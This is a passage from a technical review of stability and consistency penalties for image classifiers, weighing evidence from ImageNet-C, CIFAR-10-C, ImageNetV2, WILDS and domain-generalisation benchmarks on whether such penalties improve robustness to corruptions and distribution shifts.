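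Jacobsen and colleagues added a similarly brittle cue to a real dataset, MNIST, by placing one pixel in each training image at a position that revealed the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training data, but its error rose to 73.8% on test images without the pixel. They reduced the error with a different extra loss and did not test stability penalties. By analogy with the toy model, penalizing changes in the network's output when the added pixel changes should push it to read the digit, while penalizing changes in its output when the handwriting changes could make it depend more on the pixel.

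In the toy model, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) fit the training data equally well, and each has a penalty of zero when noise is added only to the feature it ignores. The training loss and the penalty therefore cannot be used to tell which model will remain accurate after the shift. In choosing the perturbation, the designer assumes that some changes are irrelevant to the label. This assumption has to come from knowledge of the task or from data beyond the training distribution.

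## Evidence from corrupted images

Corrupted images are a convenient test of whether stability carries over to new data, because researchers can make them from an existing test set and keep the labels. But networks trained with a stability penalty have usually also trained on altered images, which makes it harder to tell how much each method's penalty contributes beyond the effect of training on those images.

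### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severity levels.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
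| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of these corruptions and supply four others, one per group, for tuning.

On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually report the plain average error. On ImageNet-C, they often divide by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

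$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). A relative version first subtracts each network's clean error. Suppose a network's error in fog is 60% and AlexNet's is 80%, while their clean errors are 24% and 44%. The corruption error is 75%, but the relative version is 100%, because fog cost both networks 36 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it is more accurate to begin with.

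The benchmark also measures stability without using the labels. Its flip probability is the chance that the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames of a gradually altered image. Adversarial logit pairing lowered the average flip probability by 41% on Tiny ImageNet, although stronger tests found that it was not robust to attack. A method can therefore make predictions more stable under ordinary perturbations even if it fails as a defence against attackers.

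### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined a stability penalty with an unusual way of making perturbed copies:

1. Build three chains, each of which applies one to three random operations to the image, such as rotating, shearing or shifting it.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.

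With the default settings, the original supplies half of the final image on average, and each chain supplies a sixth. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but the blending keeps the copy close to the original while allowing a lot of variety. The researchers left out operations that match a test corruption, such as changes in contrast and brightness.

Each training step makes two such copies. The classification loss uses only the original, and the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between all three outputs. According to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), the penalty's weight was 12. For the three toy outputs with a divergence of 0.035, the weighted penalty would be 0.42, more than eight times the classification loss at the anchor.

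Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same network on mixed images with and without the penalty. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) also reports results with and without the penalty, on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Mixed images | Mixed images and penalty | Penalty's share of the gain |
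|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues | 73.1 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 12% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Hendrycks and colleagues | 46.7 | 60.2 | 64.1 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues | 74.6 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 14% |
| ImageNet-100-C, Kireev and colleagues | 47.5 | 52.3 | 59.3 | 59% |

On the small CIFAR images, most of the gain comes from the perturbed data. On the larger images, the penalty contributes more than half of the gain and also raises clean accuracy from 86.7% to 88.4%. The penalty also helped when Hendrycks and colleagues used simpler copies, made with single random chains and no blending, lowering the CIFAR-10-C error from 17.0% to 14.7%.

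These comparisons may overstate how much the penalty itself helps. Training with the penalty processes three versions of every image at each step, while training on labelled mixed images processes only one. Fukase and colleagues found that extra altered copies can raise accuracy without any penalty. A stricter control would apply the classification loss to the original and both mixed copies.

AugMix's overall result on CIFAR-10-C has been replicated. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an error of 11.2% without a measure of spread. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports 11.1% with the same type of network, averaged over ten runs with a spread of 0.2 points. The penalty's contribution of 1.9 points is much larger than that spread, so it is unlikely to be chance.

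On the full ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, but the published ablation covers only the CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich's standard ResNet-50 had the same clean error as the ResNet-50 trained without AugMix, 23.9%, but its mCE was almost 4 points lower. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore be unrelated to the method.

### Gaussian noise of several strengths

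*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes a simpler method, DiGN. For each copy of an image, DiGN draws a noise strength at random from a range, adds Gaussian noise of that strength and penalises the KL divergence from the clean output to the noisy one. The classification loss again uses only the clean image. DiGN varies the strength because a network can adapt to a single noise level.

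When Kireev and colleagues trained a network on labelled images, all with added noise of standard deviation 0.05, its loss was lowest on test images with nearly that much noise and higher on images with less. Leaving half the training images clean, with the noise strength tuned separately, raised accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 46.7% to 55.2% on ImageNet-100-C. Neither version used a penalty. These gains of 4.5 and 8.5 points are larger than those from adding the penalty to AugMix on the same tests, so a weak noise baseline could easily make a penalty look effective.

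On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, DiGN improved accuracy on noise corruptions by 4.2% to 18.4% over adversarial training and strong augmentation methods. Combining DiGN with such augmentation improved accuracy over all corruptions by 3.7%. The reported spreads on the CIFAR datasets are mostly below 1 point, so the gains there are unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect of the penalty is harder to separate from that of exposure to noise. The scores exclude Gaussian noise but include shot, impulse and speckle noise. Kireev and colleagues warn that excluding Gaussian noise is not enough, because training on it also affects the other noise types. The closest baseline without a penalty trains with noise of one fixed strength and averages several noisy predictions at test time. None of the baselines trains on labelled copies with varying noise. The loss on a labelled copy already includes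 a KL penalty, so such a baseline could perform nearly as well as DiGN.

### Adversarially trained networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that errors under attack and errors on noisy images have the same underlying cause. They expect reducing one to reduce the other, and recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C.

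In a linear classifier, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the label of an input at distance $r$ from the decision boundary with probability $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ implies that $r = 0.23$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 5.5, about 24 times that distance. Even rare errors under heavy noise thus imply that a much smaller perturbation in the right direction would change the label. Increasing $r$ to 0.3 would lower the error rate at the same noise level to 0.13%.

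Kireev and colleagues found that whether adversarial training helps against corruptions depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy. Training against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value gave 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 gave only 73.8%, because the loss of clean accuracy cancelled the benefit. Earlier researchers had mostly tested existing networks without adjusting this limit, and many concluded that adversarial training does not help against corruptions. Limiting the length of the whole perturbation, rather than the change to each pixel value, gave 83.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On ImageNet-100-C, the same method raised accuracy by only 0.9 points.

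A penalty on the loss gradient had little effect in the same comparison, although in theory it is equivalent to adversarial training for small enough perturbations. The Jacobian penalty that Kozyra and Reinert tested helped much more on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because it stays strong on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured stability as well as accuracy. The table gives their averages over four networks, in per cent.

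| Training | Clean error | CIFAR-10-C error | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 27.2 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 1.6 |

Adversarial training halved the flip probability but lowered the error on corrupted images by less than 2 points. Many more predictions were also wrong before the images were perturbed.

### Gains on noise and losses on fog

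A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary gradually across the image, like the shading of a sky, while high-frequency patterns make up edges and fine texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so random noise damages the high frequencies most. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this division to explain why training helps with some corruptions and not others. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises their findings as showing that networks that rely on low frequencies do better under high-frequency noise, and vice versa. This account fits the results of Kireev and colleagues, in which adversarial training, Gaussian noise and the gradient penalty all lowered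 accuracy on fog and contrast. Similarly, noise on one cue in the toy model moved the weight to the other.

Adding low-frequency noise to the training images does not always make a network more robust to low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same strength as the fog corruption at each frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency patterns but less accurate on the fog corruption itself, with 46% accuracy at the highest severity. Matching the strength at each frequency does not reproduce the structure of fog, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the statistics of natural images. Yin and colleagues also note that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because images carry most of their information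 in the low ones.

The losses on fog and contrast can be avoided. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the corruption error from 75% to 67% for fog and from 79% to 58% for contrast, its largest improvement on any corruption.

### Copies that resemble the test

The improvement on contrast may come partly from overlap between training and testing. AugMix leaves out the operation called "contrast" but keeps two related ones, which stretch or equalise an image's range of brightness. Its next largest improvement was on motion blur, from 84% to 66%. Mintun and colleagues point out that overlaying shifted copies of an image, as AugMix does, looks much like a blur, although AugMix never blurs an image directly.

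They tested whether a network makes fewer errors on a corruption that resembles the alterations it was trained on. To compare two alterations, they measured how each one changes a trained network's internal features, averaged over 100 images. They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations, and computed the distance from every test corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness.

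Only a small share of the training images has to resemble the test images for a classifier to do well on them. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues varied the proportions of training images with impulse noise and with motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. The team therefore generated 30 new corruptions and chose ten for each dataset that were far from the original 15 but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives the error in per cent. Patch Gaussian is an augmentation method that adds noise to random patches of an image.

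| Training | CIFAR-10-C | New corruptions, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-C | New corruptions, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

On the new corruptions, AugMix kept 70% of its gain for CIFAR-10 and 60% for ImageNet. Patch Gaussian kept only 33% and 12%, although the two methods had performed equally well on the original benchmark, ImageNet-C. AugMix's gain on ImageNet also varied among the new corruptions. It lowered the error on one noise type from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on a pattern called inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 76.4%.

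AugMix therefore also improves robustness to corruptions that its augmented copies don't resemble. But the table does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the mixed images, so the remaining gain could come from either. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the corruptions as a small dataset, and using ones for the final test that are dissimilar to those used for tuning.

### Margin and Consistency Supervision

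*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) presents a more recent method, MaCS, which adds two penalties to the classification loss. The first is $0.1\max(0, 1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The second is 0.5 times the KL divergence from the clean output to the output on a copy of the image with mild noise and blur. Khazem reasons that a prediction can withstand any perturbation shorter than $\gamma/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the logit differences change near the input. The first penalty raises $\gamma$, and the second should lower $L$.

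The baselines were ordinary training and three methods that change the loss or the labels, and their results are averaged over three seeds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50. Mixup was the strongest of the three methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.63 | 39.92 | 63.41 | 20.00 |
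| Mixup | 89.63 | 42.68 | 66.34 | 23.23 |
| MaCS | 91.10 | 43.48 | 69.23 | 24.60 |

MaCS has the highest accuracy in every column, but it does not narrow the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10, clean and corrupted accuracy both rose by about 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 5.8 points and corrupted accuracy by 4.6.

None of the baselines trains on labelled images with the same noise and blur, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the penalty and how much from the training data. To address the overlap between training and test corruptions, Khazem reports the CIFAR-10-C gains by corruption group. The gains were larger for the types included in the training copies (2.7 points for noise and 2.3 for blur) than for those left out (0.8 for weather and 1.3 for digital corruptions).

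The paper also contains inconsistencies. The ordinary network averages 42.4% in the breakdown by group but 39.9% in the main results. MaCS averages 43.1% in the breakdown, a gain of 0.7 points, which is impossible if every group gained at least 0.8. The paper also gives identical average margins, 2.31 before and 3.64 after, for two different networks. All the accuracies on corrupted images are surprisingly low. AugMix reaches only 44.1% on CIFAR-10-C with Khazem's ResNet-50, while Hendrycks and colleagues, Mintun and colleagues, and Kireev and colleagues all measured nearly 89% with other networks, so something in the training or the test evidently differs. Khazem has released the code, and the results need independent replication before they can count as strong evidence.

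### Larger and pretrained networks

A better network can match these gains without a stability penalty. Hendrycks and Dietterich lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 68.2% by replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNeXt-50, a related design, and to 62.2% with the larger ResNeXt-101. AugMix reached 68.4% with a ResNet-50.

Pretraining on more data also helps, and its benefit depends less on the choice of corruptions. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 that other researchers had pretrained on a very large collection of loosely labelled images. The table compares its error rate (%) with that of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and another augmentation method, DeepAugment.

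| Network | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The pretrained network was ahead by 3 points on the standard benchmark and by 9 points on the new corruptions. It was also larger, so its lead cannot be attributed to pretraining alone. Since 2021, much bigger models have been trained on up to billions of images, which must include many blurred, noisy and compressed ones. Gains measured on a small network trained from scratch are therefore weak evidence of what a penalty would add to such a model.

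Khazem ran a more relevant test on a small scale, fine-tuning five networks pretrained on ImageNet with and without the penalty. MaCS raised the CIFAR-10-C accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most accurate of the five on corrupted images, from 46.1% to 51.2%, and that of a ResNet-34 from 40.5% to 42.7%. If these figures hold up, the penalty is still useful when a network has a better starting point.

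## Evidence from natural shifts and spurious features

Natural shifts are a harder test than corruptions of whether stability carries over, because a designer cannot simply sample them during training. They also need a different measure of success, because a network that is more accurate on ordinary test images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too, even if it is no more stable.

### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

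Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They first plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for the 78 networks with ordinary training. On a log-odds scale, the points fell close to a straight line. The line gives $\beta(a)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a network with clean accuracy $a$. If a network's actual shifted accuracy is $a'$, its effective robustness is

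$$\rho = a' - \beta(a).$$

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found such lines for many other shifts, using more than 3,000 models. They replaced the log-odds with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The fit was almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.996$) for ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and nearly as good (0.984) for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, $R^2$ was 0.881 for pretrained networks and 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. On a reproduction of CIFAR-10, changing the model size, the strength of regularisation or the length of training moved networks only along the line.

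Suppose the line relating clean accuracy $a$ to shifted accuracy $a'$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a') = 0.7\,\Phi^{-1}(a)$. A clean accuracy of 90% then corresponds to a predicted shifted accuracy of 81.5%, and 95% corresponds to 87.5%. A penalty that raised clean accuracy from 90% to 95% would therefore raise shifted accuracy by 6 points even with no effective robustness.

High effective robustness is not enough either. If the network with 95% clean and 87.5% shifted accuracy guesses at random between two classes on half of its inputs, its accuracies fall to 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts only 66.2% shifted accuracy at that clean accuracy, so the network's effective robustness is about 2.5 points. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. A useful method has to improve both effective and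 relative robustness.

### Stable networks on natural images

Most of the networks in this collection came from other researchers, and Taori and colleagues did not tune them on the shifted images. The table gives their accuracy on clean and corrupted images in percent and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in percentage points.

| Network and training | Clean | Corrupted | Effective robustness |
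|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.54 | 50.78 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, labelled noisy images | 72.97 | 45.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, 4/255 | 62.42 | 32.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion extra images | 84.18 | 63.22 | 1.51 |

AugMix, which includes a stability penalty, gained 9 points on corrupted images but almost nothing on ImageNetV2 beyond what its higher clean accuracy predicts. Its effective robustness, meaning its accuracy above that prediction, is within the range of four ordinarily trained ResNet-50s in the collection (−0.77 to 0.31). The adversarially trained network has slightly positive effective robustness, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower, so it is also much less accurate on ImageNetV2.

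Across all the networks that used a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.26. This is a null result for both test sets, and it covers many methods besides stability penalties.

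Results on video were more mixed. Zheng and colleagues developed stability training because predictions jumped between neighbouring frames, and Taori and colleagues measured something similar by taking a network's worst prediction among a frame and its close neighbours. On two video collections, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but for the ResNet-50s, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. These networks lost fewer correct predictions from frame to frame, but they also made fewer correct predictions to begin with. On the first collection, ordinary training still gave clearly better accuracy on the worst frames.

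The clearest gains were on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment had an effective robustness of 10.2 points. A network that combined adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 5.7 points. Renditions often lack the fine texture of photographs, so training that makes a network less sensitive to fine detail may be unusually effective on them.

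These results do not isolate the effect of a penalty, because DeepAugment supplies altered training images and the denoising layers change the architecture. The same researchers introduced DeepAugment and ImageNet-R together, so ImageNet-R may have influenced DeepAugment's design even if nobody tuned a weight on it. On ImageNetV2, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of −0.08 points.

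### When a penalty can move a network off the line

Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a model in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds. The class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}\right).$$

If a shift multiplies the whole covariance by $\gamma$, then $\Phi^{-1}(a') = \Phi^{-1}(a)/\sqrt{\gamma}$ for every choice of weights, and no penalty can move a classifier off the line. If the shift instead adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each feature, the variance of the classifier's score becomes $w^\top\Sigma\,w + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$. For a linear model, $\|w\|^2$ is the Jacobian penalty, so among classifiers with the same clean accuracy and the same average score for each class, those with a smaller penalty are more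 accurate under this shift.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 84.1% accurate. The first feature needs a weight of 1 to give an average score of 1, and the second needs a weight of 10, so a derivative penalty strongly favours the first.

| Shift | Uses first feature | Uses second feature |
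|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Added noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| All variances double | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The same penalty helps under one shift but has no effect under the other. Miller and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10. When they added Gaussian noise independently to every pixel value, the linear fit was poor ($R^2 = 0.44$). When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

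They also allow the class means to move in a random direction that training knows nothing about. If the features have equal variance and no correlation, a linear classifier's distance from the line on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$k\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the size of the random movement divided by the standard deviation after the shift. For $k = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.049. A classifier with an expected shifted accuracy of 87.5% would land within about 1 point of it. Real images are not Gaussian clouds, but the theorem gives a precise version of the fourth premise, that the perturbations must resemble the shift. To do much better than the line, training needs information about the direction of the shift, which a designer could supply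 by choosing the right perturbation.

The regular pattern also fails on some natural data. In Camelyon17, the network must recognise tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% clean accuracy had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse after the shift.

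#### Robustness to attack after a shift

A network that withstands attacks on familiar images may not withstand them on unfamiliar ones. In the Gaussian model, an attack of length $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Suppose a classifier has $\|w\| = 1$, and its scores for the positive class have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack of length 0.5 can lower that average to 1.5. If a shift has already reduced the average to 1.4, the same attack can lower it to 0.9.

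| Test data | No attack | Attack | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Shifted | 91.9% | 81.6% | 88.8% |

Accuracy under attack falls by about twice as much as ordinary accuracy, because the shift moves more inputs close to the decision boundary. The effect could be larger or smaller in a trained network, but robustness measured on the original test set does not guarantee robustness on new data.

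### Tuning on the test shift

Whether a method appears to help can depend on the choice of validation data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods that learn from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and are then tested on a new one. Several of the eight penalise differences between domains, for example in the average and covariance of the network's internal features, but none penalises changes under input perturbation.

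They tried 20 settings of each method in each test and selected among them in three ways. The table gives average accuracy on the new domain over seven datasets. It also shows results for Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the digit's label differently in each domain, and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM seeks features for which the same final layer is best in every training domain.

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary, all data | Best other method, all data | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
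|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A training domain left out of training | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM gained 11.7 points on the spurious feature when tuned on the test domain, and nothing when tuned on the training domains. No method beat ordinary training by more than 1 point on average under any rule. The 0.9-point lead in the second row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, without which ordinary training is slightly ahead.

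Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. This applies to a stability penalty too, because a researcher could easily tune its weight and perturbations to a known test shift. Ordinary training was also a strong baseline in their experiments. On all datasets except the two based on MNIST, it already included labelled perturbed copies, made with random crops, flips and colour changes.

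### Unlabelled images from the new domain

According to the theory of label propagation, stability penalties are most likely to help when unlabelled data from the new distribution are available. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, using WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts.

Two of the methods, FixMatch and Noisy Student, use a kind of stability penalty. FixMatch uses the network's prediction on a mildly altered image as a label and trains the network to predict the same label on a strongly altered copy. It makes new labels in every batch from the start of training. Noisy Student trains a teacher on the labelled data until it converges, then trains a student on strongly altered images with the teacher's labels, and repeats this a few times. Pseudo-Label also trains on the network's own predictions,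 but without the stability penalty.

In every case, the researchers tuned the settings on labelled images from a separate shifted domain and did not use labels from the test domain. They trained on unlabelled images from the test domain, except for the wildlife data, where the unlabelled images came from other cameras. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task and measure | Ordinary | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
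|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras (F1 score averaged over species) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| Land use, later years (accuracy in the worst region, %) | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Wealth, new countries (correlation) | 0.49 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 |

FixMatch did worse than ordinary training on all four tasks, although the 1.2-point difference on wildlife is no larger than the variation between runs. Much of the harm seems to come from training on the network's own labels, and it is unclear whether FixMatch's penalty contributed. Compared with Pseudo-Label, FixMatch scored 0.7 points higher on wildlife, 3.3 higher on tumours and 1.6 lower on land use, all within the variation between runs. On the tumour data, FixMatch was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on the original hospitals (91.3% compared with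 90.6%), so its failure there was specific to the shift.

Noisy Student improved on two tasks. Its 3.0-point gain on land use is the stronger evidence, because scores there varied by only 1.5 points between ordinary runs and 0.6 points between Noisy Student runs. On the tumour data, ordinary runs varied by 7.4 points, more than the gain of 4.7. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly updating the labels, as FixMatch does, may hurt generalisation. This fits the earlier argument that an untrained network supplies poor targets. But Noisy Student also uses more data than ordinary training and trains in repeated phases, so its gains cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

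Augmentation, which trains on labelled perturbed copies, was at least as important. On the tumour data, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%. It included random colour changes, which partly imitated the natural shift because they resemble the differences in staining between hospitals. On the satellite images used to predict wealth, which have seven colour channels, the same kind of augmentation had no effect.

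Perturbations that leave the answer unchanged are not always available. In a task of finding wheat heads in photographs, cropping could remove some of them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore left out FixMatch and removed the augmentation from Noisy Student, which then did no better than ordinary training. They didn't apply augmentation to text or molecules either, because suitable methods were less developed.

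FixMatch did beat ordinary training on a shift from photographs to sketches, a common benchmark for such methods, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the negative results. Success on sketches did not predict success on data from new hospitals or later years.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Many current classifiers start from a pretrained model such as CLIP, which already handles sketches and other unusual images. The main danger is that training on a narrow dataset destroys this ability. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy on the new task but severely lowers it under distribution shift. To prevent this, it proposes a constraint that preserves the geometric arrangement of the model's internal representations.

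*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) instead regularises the function the network computes. In tests on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, sketches and wildlife photographs, most existing fine-tuning methods did better under shift than ordinary fine-tuning, but none fully restored the pretrained model's accuracy on shifted data across different architectures.

Preserving a pretrained model and making it stable are different objectives. If $\theta_0$ are the pretrained parameters and $\theta$ the current ones, a simple preservation penalty and a stability penalty are

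$$D\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, f_{\theta_0}(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad D\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, f_{\theta}(x')\big).$$

The preservation penalty keeps whatever the pretrained model does, including any reliance on a brittle cue. The stability penalty, which compares perturbed copies of an input, can remove that reliance if the perturbation changes the cue, but it can also change behaviour that worked well. A gain over ordinary fine-tuning is evidence for the stability penalty only if the same procedure does worse without it.

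### When the nuisance is known

A natural shift is easier to handle if the training data contain examples of what changes. For instance, if a hospital scans the same patients on two machines, the paired scans show how the machines differ, so nobody has to specify the differences by hand.

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) builds a penalty for this situation. Put images of the same object with the same label into a group $g$. With $m$ groups, the penalty on predictions is

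$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{x\in g}\,f(x)\Big)^{\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is 1 for the variance and ½ for the standard deviation. Another version uses the variance of the loss. For a pair with outputs $a$ and $b$, the variance is $(a-b)^2/4$, so this is a squared output-difference penalty with natural pairs in place of synthetic copies.

In the toy model, suppose (1, 1) and (1, −1) are two scans of one patient with a positive label. Their logits are 3 and −1, so the variance of the logits is 4. For general weights this variance is $w_2^2$, so the penalty acts only on the weight of the brittle cue. With $\nu = ½$ the penalty is $|w_2|$, which can bring $w_2$ to exactly zero at a finite λ.

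The variance has to be conditional on the label, because a penalty on the variance over all images would also penalize the classifier for giving different outputs to different classes. The conditional penalty has the same problem if a group contains images whose true labels differ.

#### Which comparison to penalise

Pairs are often unavailable. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines the goal without requiring them. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if changing the nuisance, while holding everything unrelated to it fixed, would not change the classifier's output. Researchers can check the consequences of this condition in ordinary data and enforce them with a penalty. However, a penalty designed for one causal structure may fail on another, as two small examples illustrate.

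In the first case, the class causes the input. Half of all patients have a disease, and the scanner type matches the diagnosis 90% of the time because sick patients usually go to a particular hospital. A perfect classifier flags 90% of the scans from one machine and 10% from the other, so a penalty on that overall difference would penalize correct predictions. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the classifier's output does not depend on the scanner, so the penalty should compare scans within each class.

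In the second case, the input causes the label. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones are informative. Popular products attract cheerful reviews and generous voters, while unpopular ones attract gloomy reviews and strict voters. Voters always find an informative review of a popular product helpful, never find an uninformative review of an unpopular one helpful, and find all other reviews helpful half the time. A classifier that accepts only informative reviews accepts half of the cheerful ones and half of the gloomy ones, so comparing overall acceptance rates gives no penalty. But among reviews voted helpful, it accepts 67% of the cheerful ones and 100% of the gloomy ones, so comparing rates within each class would penalize the invariant classifier.

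#### The cost of invariance

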